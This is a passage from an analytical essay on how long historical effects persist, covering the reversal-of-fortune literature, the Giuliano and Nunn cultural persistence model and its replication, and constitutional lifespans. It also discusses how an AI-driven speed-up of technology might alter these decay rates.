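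A more serious problem is that density may measure something other than prosperity. When Acemoglu and colleagues included density and town dwelling in the same regression, density kept its strong negative coefficient, while the coefficient on towns became small, positive and insignificant. They took this as a sign that density shaped the institutions colonisers chose. But density is also the inverse of land per person, and land may have mattered directly.

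Francis (2021), in *The ‘Reversal of Fortune’*, argues that the industrial world's trade enriched places with empty land, whatever their institutions. Australia had vast land that nobody could farm profitably for export until shipping became cheap in the nineteenth century. Settlers then came, and Australia became rich. Egypt had little spare land, and cheap factory textiles destroyed the handicrafts that had employed its peasants in the quiet seasons. Francis gives two cases and no regression, but this explanation fits the density results as well as the institutional one does. It also fits the positive $\phi$, because freight costs fell as British industry grew.

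### Following peoples instead of places

An advantage can belong to a place, to the people who live there or to the rules they live under, and each kind may last for a different length of time. In 1500 almost everyone in what is now the United States was Native American, and today most of the population has ancestors from the Old World. India had almost no such change in population. The geographer Jared Diamond uses this contrast in his commentary *Reversals of national fortune, and social science methodologies* to explain why comparing territories can mislead.

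To follow people, one needs to know where their ancestors lived. Putterman and Weil (2008), in *Post-1500 Population Flows and the Long Run Determinants of Economic Growth*, built a table that gives, for every country, the share of its population in 2000 that descends from the inhabitants of each other country in 1500. About 18.5% of Americans' ancestry, for instance, traces to what is now the United Kingdom. If $m_{ij}$ is the share of country $i$'s people whose ancestors lived in country $j$, and $Z_j$ is some measure of $j$'s development in 1500, then the ancestral development of country $i$ is

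$$\tilde{Z}_i = \sum_j m_{ij} Z_j.$$

If 80% of a country's people descend from a place that scores 10 and 20% from a place that scores 0, the country has an ancestral score of 8, even if its own territory scored 0.

With this adjustment, *Persistence of Fortune* (Chanda, Cook and Putterman, 2014) confirmed the reversal for territories but found none for people and their descendants. Its supplementary results show how much the result depends on migration. The table gives the link between population density in 1500 and income in 1995, first by territory and then by ancestry, with standard errors in brackets.

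| Countries compared | Number | By territory | By ancestry |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Colonies outside the Americas | 56 | −0.32 (0.09) | 0.10 (0.12) |
| Colonies with low immigration | 37 | 0.08 (0.07) | 0.08 (0.07) |
| All non-European countries with low migration | 55 | 0.17 (0.11) | 0.18 (0.11) |

In colonies that few people moved to, population density in 1500 is necessarily almost the same whether measured for the territory or for the places where residents' ancestors lived, and there is no reversal. The two measures also predict schooling differently. Territories that were denser in 1500 had significantly fewer years of schooling in 2010, while countries whose residents' ancestors came from denser places had somewhat more, though not significantly.

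Chanda and colleagues make a stronger case that there was no reversal among peoples than that early advantages persisted, at least when they use population density as the measure. When they leave out the neo-Europes and city-states and control for latitude, the coefficient on ancestral density is 0.03, with a standard error of 0.09. In *Ancestry and Long-Run Growth Reading Club*, a post on Bet On It, the economist Bryan Caplan calls the study extremely convincing but notes the same fragility. Chanda replied there that researchers can't measure towns or density in 1500 well, and that the sample for towns is small. That is probably true, but these problems equally weaken the evidence for the original reversal, which uses the same measures.

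Chanda and colleagues take their result to mean that migrants carried the technical and social advantages of their homelands with them, and that institutions mattered less than people's skills. The evidence does not separate the effects of skills and institutions as cleanly as they suggest. Acemoglu and colleagues also think the arrival of settlers was decisive, but because settlers demanded property rights. They report that a country's income today is unrelated to its present racial composition after controlling for other factors, but they admit that poor schooling may be one of the main ways in which extractive institutions kept countries poor.

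Settlers also took land from the people already there and often kept the best of it. A country with many descendants of Europeans would therefore look prosperous in the statistics even if its original inhabitants, many of whom did not survive, gained nothing. In these cases, "persistence of fortune" applies to the newcomers, even though the relative wealth of the place reversed.

### Roots older than 1500

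The economists Diego Comin, William Easterly and Erick Gong scored the technologies in use in the territories of today's countries at dates from 1000 BC to 1500 AD. They found that places ahead at one date tended to be ahead at the next, and that technology in 1500 predicts income today. Maloney and Valencia Caicedo (2016), in *The persistence of fortune*, cite this work among the evidence that patterns of prosperity have lasted for thousands of years.

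Chanda and colleagues applied the ancestry adjustment to this index for 1500. Controlling for latitude, they found that a country with ancestral technology one standard deviation higher had roughly 70% higher income in 2009. Unlike density, ancestral technology still predicts income when the neo-Europes and city-states are left out.

The date at which farming began seems to matter too. Chanda and Putterman report a calculation by the economists Douglas Hibbs and Ola Olsson that differences in this date explain 53% of the variation in countries' income in 1997. That would mean an effect lasting thousands of years. But the estimated dates take only six values, from about 9,800 years ago in the Fertile Crescent to about 5,000 years ago in sub-Saharan Africa and North America, because they are based on the wild plants and animals of broad regions. A regression on a hundred countries therefore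 compares only six starting dates. Anything else that distinguishes Europe and the Middle East from Africa can be mistaken for an effect of early farming, which is an especially severe form of Kelly's objection to persistence studies.

The change over recent decades is more informative, because the regions stay the same while incomes change. Among former colonies, again controlling for latitude, each extra thousand years of ancestral farming was associated with 27% higher income in 1960 and 38% in 2009, though the two samples differ slightly. Chanda and Putterman find the same tendency in growth rates. They argue that the reversal was an exception confined to the colonial era, from about 1500 to 1960, and that countries with an early start, such as China and India, have grown faster since.

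They add that early starters' yearly growth advantage after 1960 was several times their yearly disadvantage before. That supports their claim that the reversal was being undone quickly, but much of it remained. If the advantage was four times the disadvantage, 38 years of it would make up a third of the ground lost over 460 years.

This history is awkward for both views of persistence. The effect of an early start was strong in 1500 and apparently negative among colonies for centuries afterward, and then it grew again. Researchers measuring the effect in 1900 would have concluded that the old advantages were gone. Perhaps they were, and something else about these countries explains their later growth. But if the early start caused that growth, an effect can disappear from the data for two centuries without having ended.

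Caplan's further objection to these deep-roots studies is that a society that was backward in antiquity, successful in 1500 and poor today has undergone a reversal, whatever its ancient history predicts. Farming and state history perform best after the ancestry adjustment, but they are the least direct measures of how well people were doing in 1500. He thinks technology is the most credible of the five measures, and it does show persistence.

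### Colonisation or industry

If industry alone had caused the reversal, it should also appear in Europe, which industrialised without being colonised. Acemoglu and colleagues ran the same regression for 43 countries that Europeans never colonised, including those in Europe, and found the opposite sign. Countries with an urban share ten percentage points higher in 1500 had, on average, about twice the income in 1995 (a coefficient of 0.068, standard error 0.023). In Europe alone the coefficient was 0.077. Industrialisation therefore left the ranking roughly intact in countries that kept their people and governments.

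Even within Europe, the ranking was far from fixed. Urbanisation in 1500 explains only 27% of the variation in modern income there. Chanda and Putterman note that north-western Europe, once a hinterland of the Mediterranean civilisations, came to dominate them.

Colonisation alone doesn't explain the reversal either. Spain had controlled Mexico and Peru for more than two centuries by 1750, yet they were still among the richer parts of the New World. Wherever colonisation brought few immigrants, the old ranking did not reverse even after industrialisation. The reversal required both large-scale settlement and the new economy of the nineteenth century. Settlement determined who lived in a territory and under what rules, and industry and the trade it created determined how much those differences affected its prosperity.

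That conclusion is more secure than any claim about which part of what settlers brought mattered most. Countries also did not escape colonisation at random, which weakens the comparison. Chanda and Putterman suggest that late farming and weak states made a country more likely to be colonised. Never-colonised countries may therefore have started with stronger institutions or technology, which could have helped them through industrialisation.

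Within countries, places kept their advantages better than the national figures suggest. Maloney and Valencia Caicedo contrast the reversal between countries with persistence in the location of economic activity within the Americas. They report in *The population centres that Columbus found in 1492 persist as major cities* (LSE Business Review, 2017) that large cities today often stand where people clustered before Columbus. Mexico City stands on the site of the Aztec capital, even though the conquest destroyed the Aztec state, most of its population died, and the economy was rebuilt twice. As with the bombed cities of Japan, the location continued to attract people through a shock that changed almost everything else.

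### Learning from a single case

The reversal can show that Thorstad's unstated premise, that effects keep ending at about the same pace as before, has failed at least once. Because it is a single event, it is not enough to estimate the probability that a new regime will overturn an old order, or the rate at which it would do so. Acemoglu and colleagues found that population density and urbanisation in 1000 predicted the same measures in 1500, both in the lands that Europeans later colonised and elsewhere. An observer in 1700 who had these data and saw that India and Mexico were still richer than the English colonies to the north would reasonably have expected the ranking to last, but by 1820 it no longer held.

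The people who shaped the colonies had little reason to expect these results. In the eighteenth century, European powers wanted sugar islands and paid little attention to Canada, which Voltaire supposedly dismissed as a "few acres of snow". The settlers who demanded property rights wanted them for themselves and could not have known that factories would one day make those rights worth so much more. This bears on Thorstad's argument from washing out. The consequences of the choice lasted and grew, but nobody making it had much reason to expect a good outcome rather than a bad one. To use amplification deliberately, a person would have to know in advance which inheritance will become valuable under the next regime.

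The institutional explanation is strongest in its claim that early industry rewarded broad property rights because it needed investors, inventors and entrepreneurs from outside the ruling elite. The analogy with AI is weakest here, because advanced AI could do much of that work itself. A government or company might then become rich without the cooperation of many people, so the advantage that industry gave to inclusive institutions could shrink, and AI might amplify concentrated power instead. The Pentagon's contract language could be an example of a choice that becomes more important when AI replaces people. A clause about which orders a chatbot may refuse matters little while soldiers carry out the orders, but much more if AI systems do.

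## Whether persistence is weaker where change is faster

The reversal happened only once, but many places changed at different speeds during the same centuries. Comparing them shows whether old events have weaker lasting effects where change is faster. If they do, that is some evidence that advanced AI would make the effects of earlier choices disappear faster.

### When an estimate carries over

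A persistence study measures an average over the places in its sample, and that average depends on what those places were like. Let $\rho(m)$ be the share of an effect that survives a generation in a place with characteristics $m$, such as the speed of economic change or the number of people moving in. If $p(m)$ is the share of places in the sample with those characteristics, the study estimates

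$$\bar\rho = \sum_m \rho(m)\,p(m).$$

The average persistence rate would be different in a future with a different share of fast-changing places. Suppose 90% of an effect survives each generation where change is slow and 50% where it is fast. A sample with equal numbers of slow and fast places gives an average of 70%. If nine out of ten places change fast in the future, the average would be $0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times 0.5 = 54\%$.

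A researcher can make this correction only if she knows which characteristics make the effect stronger or weaker, has measured them, and has observed a range that includes their future values. Outside that range, she has no $\rho(m)$ to put into the sum, however large her sample is.

Advanced AI would probably violate the condition about range. If it compressed a century of invention into a decade, no farming or industrial society would be a comparable case. It might also change characteristics that never varied before, such as institutions' dependence on human staff, and no regression on historical data can estimate the effects of those changes. Comparisons within the historical record are still the nearest available test, since they show at least whether $\rho$ falls as change speeds up, over the speeds that people have lived through.

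### Why tradition pays in a stable world

Cooks in many parts of Latin America traditionally boil dried maize in water with limestone or ash before mashing it. This prevents pellagra, a niacin deficiency that people can get from living mostly on maize, although the method's inventors did not know that. Copying their parents served later cooks well because the problem stayed the same from one generation to the next. *Understanding Cultural Persistence and Change* (Giuliano and Nunn, 2021) turns this idea from evolutionary anthropology into a small model and tests it.

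In the model, each person chooses once in life between two actions. One suits the current environment and yields $b$, and the other yields $-b$. In each generation there is a probability $D$ of a shock, after which the two actions are equally likely to be the right one. Some people give up $k$, which is smaller than $b$, to find out which action is right, so they always end up with $b - k$. The others, the traditionalists, give up nothing and copy a random member of the previous generation.

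A traditionalist surely gets $b$ only if the chain of copying leads back to somebody who found out, with no shock since then. If a shock has happened, she is right half the time, and her average payoff is zero. When a share $x$ of people are traditionalists, the chance that the chain has exactly $t$ links and no shock is $x^{t-1}(1-x)(1-D)^t$. Adding up over all $t$ gives an expected payoff of

$$\frac{b(1-x)(1-D)}{1-x(1-D)}.$$

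This falls as $x$ rises, because when most people copy, few have checked. People with higher payoffs have more children, who inherit their type, so the mix shifts until both types do equally well. Setting the two payoffs equal gives the steady share of traditionalists,

$$x^* = \frac{k - bD}{k(1-D)},$$

as long as $D$ is below $k/b$. Above that, nobody follows tradition.

The share of traditionalists, $x^*$, is also a persistence rate. Suppose everyone follows a custom and a shock makes it obsolete. People who find things out for themselves drop it at once, so a share $x^*$ still follows it in the first generation. The next generation's traditionalists copy from that mixture, and the share drops to $(x^*)^2$. After $t$ generations without another shock, it is $(x^*)^t$. The table sets $b = 1$.

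| Cost of learning, $k$ | Chance of a shock, $D$ | Share of traditionalists | Still following an obsolete custom after five generations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.83 | 40% |
| 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.36 | 0.6% |
| 0.4 | 0.4 or more | 0 | 0% |
| 0.15 | 0.1 | 0.37 | 0.7% |

With generations of 20 years, the half-life of an obsolete custom is about 76 years in the top row and about 13 years in the second. Lowering the learning cost from 0.4 to 0.15 shortens the half-life nearly as much as tripling the likelihood of shocks.

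Giuliano and Nunn do not apply the model to AI, so this is an extrapolation. AI might raise $D$. If ten generations' worth of shocks arrived in one, a $D$ of 0.1 would become $1 - 0.9^{10} = 0.65$, well above the threshold of 0.4, and tradition would die out. AI might also lower $k$ by giving everybody cheap expert advice. Both changes would shorten persistence. But if the AI transition made the world so hard to understand that $k$ rose above $b$, learning would not be worthwhile and everyone would copy. Customs would then last indefinitely, even if they no longer suited anyone.

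### Seventy generations of climate

To test the model, Giuliano and Nunn needed a measure of $D$ that people had not influenced. They used temperatures that climate scientists had reconstructed from tree rings, ice cores, corals and sediments. For each area of about 555 by 555 kilometres, they calculated the average temperature in each of the seventy 20-year generations between 500 and 1900, and used the standard deviation of these averages as the area's instability. They matched this to the traditional homelands of 1,292 ethnic groups, and then to people alive today through their ancestry. Across countries, ancestral instability averages 0.25 with a standard deviation of 0.11.

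They first looked at how much people value tradition, using a World Values Survey question that describes a person to whom family and religious customs are important and asks respondents how similar they are to that person, on a six-step scale. In countries whose ancestral instability is one standard deviation higher, the average answer is 0.20 points lower, or 36% of the standard deviation between countries, after controls for income, distance from the equator and historical development. The relationship also holds in a stricter comparison between ethnic groups within the same country, but it is small, at 0.08 points or about 5% of the standard deviation between individuals.

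Giuliano and Nunn come closer to measuring persistence itself. They tested whether a country's past practice predicts its present practice less well if its ancestral climate was unstable. For women's employment, the link between 1970 and 2012 is $0.717 - 1.66 \times$ instability. It is 0.66 in the country with the most stable ancestral climate and $-0.04$, indistinguishable from zero, in the country with the least stable. The table applies their estimates to countries one standard deviation below and above the average for this comparison (instability of about 0.15 and 0.33).

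| Past practice and present practice | Countries | Link where ancestral climate was stable | Link where it was unstable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Women's employment in 1970 and in 2012 | 77 | 0.47 | 0.17 |
| Women's part in pre-industrial farming and their employment in 2012 | 165 | 0.39 | 0.08 |
| Polygamy, traditional and present | 109 | 0.52 | 0.13 |
| Cousin marriage, traditional and present | 60 | 0.20 | −0.03 |

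The practices are measured on different scales, so the rows can't be compared with one another. Only the employment row uses the same measure at two known dates. If the link faded at a constant rate over those 42 years, its half-life would be about 38 years in the stable case and 16 years in the unstable one. These figures are rough, because measurement error also weakens the link, but few studies come as close to showing a persistence rate that varies with the speed of past change.

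Climate could affect what people do today directly, not only through custom, so Giuliano and Nunn studied people in the United States whose ancestors came from elsewhere. They compared married women who live in the same area and have an immigrant mother. One standard deviation more climatic instability in the mother's country was associated with a 4.4 percentage point lower chance of having a husband from that country (average 32%). For men, the estimates are about half as large or less, and at best marginally significant. In a sample of 3.3 million descendants of immigrants, one standard deviation more instability was associated with a 3.1 percentage point lower chance of speaking a foreign language at home (average 12%). Sons' education also resembles their fathers' less closely in families from countries with unstable climates. The estimate for occupation has the same sign but is less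 precise.

Immigrants chose to move and may differ from people who stayed. Indigenous peoples of North America did not select themselves in this way. Among 128,005 Native Americans in the US census, those whose people's homeland was one standard deviation more unstable were 12 percentage points less likely to speak an Indigenous language at home, compared with an average of 18% who do. The same pattern holds among Indigenous peoples in Canada.

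All four comparisons agree with the model. But they all use the same temperature map, and instability is higher far from the equator, away from large bodies of water and in richer countries. Giuliano and Nunn control for latitude and income, and their results hold when they exclude countries that received large migrations after 1500. Even so, smooth maps like this one predicted modern outcomes by chance in Kelly's experiments with random noise. This problem is more likely to affect the comparisons between countries than those between neighbours of different ancestry.

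### What the replication left standing

The comparisons between neighbours were also affected by coding mistakes. Bertoli, Clerc and colleagues (2026) replicated the article in *Economic Inquiry* under the same title, *Understanding cultural persistence and change*, and checked its description of the regressions against the computer code. In the 2024 version of their paper, they list 26 coding mistakes and correct the 14 that could be fixed with the published files. They report that 9 of the 17 main estimates then became indistinguishable from zero.

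(The count may be one too high. They describe the language estimate for people living with their parents, which fell from −0.767 to −0.427, as having lost significance, but their own table marks it as significant at the 5% level.)

Some of the article's problems are plain errors. It uses the 1930 census to identify who spoke an Indigenous language at home, but that census did not ask about this. The data for that year contain 1,951 speakers, 1,860 of them Navajo or Hopi, and none for 68 of the 83 peoples. Later censuses asked only people aged five and over, and the code counted younger children as not speaking the language. The code also gave French Canadians the linguistic distance of English speakers, as if their ancestors had spoken English.

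Other items on the list are disagreements about method, the most consequential of which concerns people who live outside any metropolitan area identified in the data. The article reports comparing people in the same location, but the code treats all of these people as living in one place, whether they live in rural Maine or rural Arizona. They make up at least a quarter of the immigrant language sample and at least 60% of the Indigenous one. Bertoli and colleagues drop them. Giuliano and Nunn (2024) object in their reply, *A Note on "Understanding Cultural Persistence and Change"*, that this removes rural America, where attitudes to tradition differ most from those in cities. They divide rural residents by state instead, and the estimates barely change, from −0.447 to −0.423 for language and from −0.492 to −0.489 for women's marriages. Dividing rural residents by state is better than treating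 rural America as one place or leaving it out.

Giuliano and Nunn are also right about a second group, people with ancestors from India, the Philippines, Puerto Rico and other places where English is an official language. Bertoli and colleagues exclude them because the article said that it had done so. This makes the code match the text but doesn't improve the test, because a family from India can pass on Hindi.

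The table shows how the corrections change the main estimates, with standard errors in brackets where a single estimate is given. More negative numbers mean that ancestral instability weakens tradition or its transmission more.

| Estimate | Original | Corrected, with rural residents | Corrected, without rural residents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Women marrying within their mother's country of origin | −0.492 (0.178) | −0.489 (0.178) | −0.528 (0.209) |
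| Speaking a foreign language at home | −0.447 (0.168) | not given | −0.003 (0.179) |
| Passing on a foreign language, from father and from mother | −0.80 and −0.89 | not given | about −1.1 for both |
| Speaking an Indigenous language at home | −1.097 (0.358) | −1.290 (0.424) | −0.364 (0.268) |
| Passing on an Indigenous language, from the father | −0.838 (0.202) | −0.902 (0.169) | −1.041 (0.483) |
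| Passing on an Indigenous language, from the mother | −0.690 (0.198) | −0.878 (0.196) | −0.185 (0.438) |

The estimate for speaking a foreign language at home disappears under the corrections that Bertoli and colleagues prefer. But this estimate reflects several things, including how many families still spoke the language a generation ago. The rows about passing on a language come closer to measuring a persistence rate, since they show how much more likely a child is to speak the language if the parent does, and how that changes with ancestral instability. For foreign languages, this relationship became stronger after the corrections, as Giuliano and Nunn point out in their reply.

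With the corrected figures, the link between parent and child is roughly $0.8 - 1.1 \times$ instability. This gives about 0.51 for families from a country one standard deviation more stable than average and 0.36 for families from one that is one standard deviation less stable. If every generation passed the language on at the same rate, about 13% of an initial difference between two families would remain after three generations in the stable case and 5% in the unstable one.

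The estimates for Indigenous people remain strong after the corrections when the sample includes rural residents, but most weaken a great deal when it doesn't, as Giuliano and Nunn concede. They suggest that the smaller sample makes the estimates less precise, and that Indigenous people in large cities may keep few traditions whatever their ancestors' climate was. Both explanations are plausible, but neither is evidence for the effect. The corrections also reduce the sample from 83 peoples to 19, a small number for a claim about climates across a continent.

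The replication does not cover the comparisons between countries, so it does not affect the results on women's work, polygamy and cousin marriage. The published abstract concludes only that the link between an unstable ancestral climate and tradition looks "more nuanced" once the code matches the article. This milder wording fits the tables better than the abstract of the 2024 discussion paper, which said that the corrected estimates were almost always smaller. The corrected results are still fair evidence that parents pass on less where their ancestors' world was less stable, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

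### Trading towns, tractors and Roman roads

Climate is a remote stand-in for the changes AI would bring. The study of German towns offers a more direct comparison, because some of the towns changed much faster than others. Voigtländer and Voth found that medieval pogroms predicted twentieth-century anti-Semitism significantly less well in towns of the Hanseatic League, a medieval association of trading cities in northern Germany, and in southern German cities that were open to trade. The link was also markedly weaker in towns that grew quickly after 1750. Giuliano and Nunn cite these findings as support for their model, arguing that such towns were less stable.

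The German evidence also has weaknesses. It includes only 20 attacks on Jews in the 1920s, so dividing the towns by trade or growth leaves very few attacks in each group. The Hanseatic towns are in the north, and the extra Nazi vote in pogrom towns was smaller outside Bavaria anyway, so part of the Hanseatic difference may be regional. This objection applies less to the southern trading cities. Relative geographical isolation had no direct effect on persistence in the study, which is odd if contact with outsiders weakens old attitudes.

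Voigtländer and Voth attribute much of the local continuity to a lack of mobility. Half of their towns had no more than about 9,000 inhabitants in 1933, and for centuries few people moved in or married across town lines. Persistence fell where industrialisation brought many migrants. If low mobility explains the continuity, growth may have shortened persistence by changing who lived in a town, without changing anyone's mind. If a town triples in size because of newcomers whose attitudes match the national average, its difference from that average shrinks to a third, even if every old family teaches its children the same attitudes as before.

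This matters for extrapolating to AI because AI could bring rapid growth without migration. Software and robots could multiply a town's output while the same families stayed. In the earlier formula, the relevant characteristic $m$ would be the share of newcomers, and nineteenth-century economic growth would only have been a proxy for it.

*The Political Legacy of American Slavery* (2016), by the political scientists Avidit Acharya, Matthew Blackwell and Maya Sen, found that white people in Southern counties where slavery was common in 1860 are more conservative on race today than white people in other Southern counties. The difference is smaller where farms mechanised early. They argue that after the Civil War, landowners who needed cheap Black labour had an economic motive to enforce racist norms and laws, that families passed the attitudes on, and that machines weakened the motive. Counties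 did not mechanise at random, so other differences between them could explain some of the pattern. In this explanation, the general speed of change mattered less than whether a new machine removed the interest that had sustained the old attitudes.

*Resetting the Urban Network* (2018), by Guy Michaels and Ferdinand Rauch, compares the locations of towns in Britain and France after the western Roman Empire fell. Town life collapsed for a time in Britain but continued in France. When towns grew again in the Middle Ages, French towns stood on Roman sites more often than British ones did, and this difference is still visible today. The new British towns had better access than French towns to navigable water, at a time when goods moved mainly by boat.

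Britain and France have both since gone through the Industrial Revolution, railways and motorways, and none of this removed the difference between them. Britain differs in that town life there stopped completely about 1,500 years ago. France changed as much in the long run, but its old towns never became so empty that people had no reason to settle in them. For towns, a break in continuity therefore seems to matter more than the pace of change before or after it. An extremely fast transition that left people, buildings and owners in place might preserve more than a slower collapse.

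### Speeds outside the record

The comparisons support a rule that persistence is weaker where change is faster, but only in some cases. Customs that families pass on to their children fade sooner among people whose ancestors lived through more change, and local attitudes fade sooner in towns that drew many newcomers. The rule does not cover the location of towns. It also fails for the institutions of former colonies if Acemoglu and colleagues are right that industrialisation made the effects of those institutions larger. Even where the rule holds, it might not extend to the speeds of change that advanced AI could bring, for several reasons.

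The link between women's employment in 1970 and in 2012 already reaches zero at the top of the observed range of instability, about 0.46. If the link kept falling in a straight line up to an instability of 0.9, it would be $0.717 - 1.66 \times 0.9 = -0.78$. Countries where the most women worked in 1970 would then tend to have the fewest at work in 2012, and nothing in the theory suggests that. The line must bend somewhere beyond the data, and we cannot tell from the data where or how.

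A less obvious reason is that Giuliano and Nunn measured instability in the lives of people's ancestors. Their American comparisons are between people who live in the same area but whose ancestors' climates, mostly centuries ago, were more or less changeable. The results therefore show that a long history of change leaves people less attached to custom, but not what happens when life suddenly speeds up for people with a stable history. The model suggests that very little would happen at first. If a society had settled at 83% traditionalists and the chance of a shock then jumped, the children of the 83% would still copy their elders, because the mix of types shifts only over generations. Old customs would persist at the old rate for some time while suiting people less and less. People who can see that others do better by thinking for themselves might switch sooner. Giuliano and Nunn note that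 a version of the model in which people choose their type has the same steady state, but how quickly people would switch is an open question.

The direction of the effect may even depend on how often change occurs. For North America, Giuliano and Nunn had much finer data, a yearly drought index built from 1,845 tree-ring records, so they could separate changes between generations from changes between years. Native Americans were less likely to speak their language at home if drought conditions in their homelands had changed more from one generation to the next (−0.790, standard error 0.282), but more likely to if conditions had varied more from year to year (0.595, standard error 0.225). The Canadian data show no clear effect of yearly variation, and the American figures rely on the same census records that Bertoli and colleagues criticised, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

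Giuliano and Nunn argue that large swings within a lifetime make it harder to learn which action suits the environment, so people rely more on custom. The model cannot fully represent this, because each person in it chooses only once. If AI transformed the world several times in one lifetime, even a correct choice would become obsolete. Such change could weaken or strengthen old customs, depending on whether people, perhaps with AI's help, could work out what suited the new conditions before those conditions changed again.

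## Whether persistence runs on years, generations or economic growth

Giuliano and Nunn counted time in 20-year generations, whereas the 225-year half-life for the German towns came from a loss per year. This difference matters little for the past, because people in every century had children at roughly similar ages and a loss per generation converts easily into a loss per year. But AI might make technology change ten times faster while people still have children at 30, and the two units would then give very different forecasts. We can't learn much about the AI transition from a historical decay rate until we know what drives the decay.

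### Four clocks

An effect might fade with time alone, as paper rots and buildings crumble. It might fade because people die and their successors learn only part of what they knew or believed. Economic growth can also shrink it, since an old source of wealth such as a landed estate makes up a smaller share of the total each time output doubles. Or it might disappear along with a technology, as most blacksmiths' skills did when cars replaced horses. Persistence can be measured against any of these processes, and advanced AI would not speed them all up equally.

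Suppose an effect has lost 20% of its size in every 25-year generation. Its half-life is $\ln 0.5/\ln 0.8 = 3.1$ generations, or about 78 years. If the economy grew by 2% a year over that time, the half-life is also 2.2 doublings of output. The historical data fit all three descriptions equally well, but they give different forecasts.

| What drives the loss | What changes | New half-life |
| --- | --- | --- |
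| Passing years | Nothing | 78 years |
| Replacement of people | Nothing | 78 years |
| Replacement of people | Nobody replaces the holders | No loss by this route |
| Doublings of output | Growth rises from 2% to 4.5% a year | 35 years |
| Doublings of output | Growth rises from 2% to 30% a year | 6 years |
| Replacement of technology | Turnover becomes ten times faster | 8 years |

Most real effects probably depend on several clocks. If clock $j$ completes $v_j$ units a year, the hazard is

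$$h(t) = \sum_j k_j\,v_j(t),$$

where $k_j$ is the loss per unit on a continuous scale, so that a 20% loss counts as $-\ln 0.8 = 0.223$. A persistence study estimates at best the total, which is 0.89% a year in the example. Suppose a tenth of that came from new technology and the rest from the replacement of people. If technology then turned over ten times faster and nobody replaced the holders any more, the hazard would still be 0.89%, and the half-life would still be 78 years. With an even split between the two causes, the half-life would drop to 16 years.

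### Cases in which the clocks disagree

To tell whether persistence depends on years, generations or economic growth, one needs periods or places in which these advanced at different speeds relative to one another. World output has grown at very different rates over time. *Hyperbolic growth*, an essay that uses estimates by the economic historian Brad DeLong, puts the first doubling after the year 0 at 1,000 years and the next at about 600, ending in 1570. The following doublings took about 200, 100, 40, 40, 20, 15 and 20 years, the last ending in 1995.

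By this count, output doubled about four times between the Black Death and the 1920s, so the estimated 225-year half-life of the link between medieval and modern anti-Semitism equals about 1.6 doublings. The link should halve again by about 2150 if it weakens with time, but should already have done so by the early 1960s if it weakens with output growth. A third observation of the same towns could distinguish these possibilities, although Nazi rule, the war and the large movements of people that followed would make the result hard to interpret.

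Doublings may also be the wrong unit for growth. In *Additive Growth*, Philippon (2023) finds that productivity rises by roughly equal amounts each year, not by equal percentages, and that these amounts increased only around 1650, 1830 and 1930. If productivity rises each year by 2% of today's level, it doubles in 50 years and takes another 100 to double again. Effects that fade with each doubling would then last longer and longer, all else equal, so the choice of unit matters even without AI.

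Language use in immigrant families follows generational turnover more closely. Economic growth seldom makes adults who grew up speaking Polish forget it, and the language disappears mainly when their children do not learn it. But the loss from one generation to the next differs between families, so the number of generations alone does not predict how much persists. In the corrected American figures, a difference between families halves in about one generation if their ancestral climate was stable, and in about 0.7 generations if it was unstable.

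Attitudes are less tied to births, because people can change their minds. If people held opinions from age 20 to 80 and every age group were the same size, new adults would replace a sixtieth of the adult population each year, or 42% in 25 years. If all of them rejected a custom and everyone else kept it, 58% of adults would still follow it. Even if adult life ended at 60, 38% would still follow it.

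Some societies have changed faster than this allows. Giuliano and Nunn mention the village of Peri on the island of Manus and the Polynesian community of Tikopia, which gave up their traditional practices for European customs within one generation. English Puritans on Providence Island, off the coast of Nicaragua, abandoned their traditional values in the early seventeenth century and took up large-scale slavery and privateering. Many of the people who had held the old customs must have dropped them. Giuliano and Nunn chose these striking cases to show that rapid change happens, so we can't infer from them how common it is. But the cases do show that an attitude could disappear even if the people who held it never died, if their surroundings changed.

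### How long constitutions last

National constitutions are useful for measuring persistence because historians can usually date when they were adopted and when they ended. The abstract of *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* gives a mean lifespan of 17 years since 1789. In *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, the political scientists Zachary Elkins and James Melton and the law professor Tom Ginsburg put the median lifespan at 19 years. If constitutions ended at a constant rate, a median of 19 years would mean that 3.6% of surviving constitutions end each year, a sixth end within five years, and 2.6% reach the age of 100.

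Fourteen of about 900 constitutions, or 1.6%, actually reached 100 years, according to a report by the news site The Local on the bicentenary of Norway's constitution. But many of the 900 were too young to have reached 100, so the true survival rate must be higher. It may well exceed 2.6%, which would mean that some constitutions face a much lower hazard than others.

The University of Illinois' *well constituted constitutions* (2007) reports that constitutions last on average about 10 years in Africa, 12.4 in Latin America, 19 in Asia and 32 in western Europe. The passage of time can't explain these differences, because a year is equally long everywhere. Generational turnover can't either, since generations in western Europe are not three times as long as in Africa.

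Fast economic or technical change also doesn't seem to shorten the life of a constitution. The legal scholar Brian Christopher Jones counted 95 constitutions across 25 countries (western Europe, the United States and Canada) and found a mean duration of 43 years. His region and dates differ from those behind the Illinois figure. The constitutions now in force are on average 105 years old. None of the 25 countries has written a new one in the twenty-first century, although computers and the internet have replaced much of the technology their governments used.

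Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2007), in a working-paper version of *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*, instead find that wars and other crises destabilise constitutions, and they treat executives' ambition as a main threat. New leaders in the Soviet Union and China, for example, tended to bring in new constitutions, as in 1936, 1977 and 1982. So how long a constitution lasts seems to depend on political events, which are not among the four clocks. AI could make these events more frequent by causing crises, or rarer by keeping one leader in power. The average lifespan of 17 years does not help to decide between these possibilities.

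A long-lived constitution is also weaker evidence of persistence than it looks. Ginsburg and Melton attribute the 200-year survival of Norway's constitution largely to how easily Norwegians can amend it. A clause may last much less time than the document, so someone who wants a particular rule to last should look at how long that clause survived.

### A century of progress in a decade

The table's tenfold speed-up of technology is a serious forecast. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI will probably produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years, starting soon after AI systems can together do as much research as all human researchers. They start from a standard equation for the growth of technology,

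$$\frac{\dot A}{A} = \alpha\, S^{\lambda} A^{-\beta}.$$

$A$ is the level of technology, $S$ is research effort and $\alpha$ is a constant. They set $\lambda$ at 0.75, because researchers working at the same time sometimes duplicate each other's work, and $\beta$ at 2.4, because ideas get harder to find as technology advances. Research effort has grown by about 4% a year. At that pace, the equation gives steady productivity growth of $0.75 \times 4\%/2.4 = 1.25\%$ a year, or about 3.5-fold in a century.

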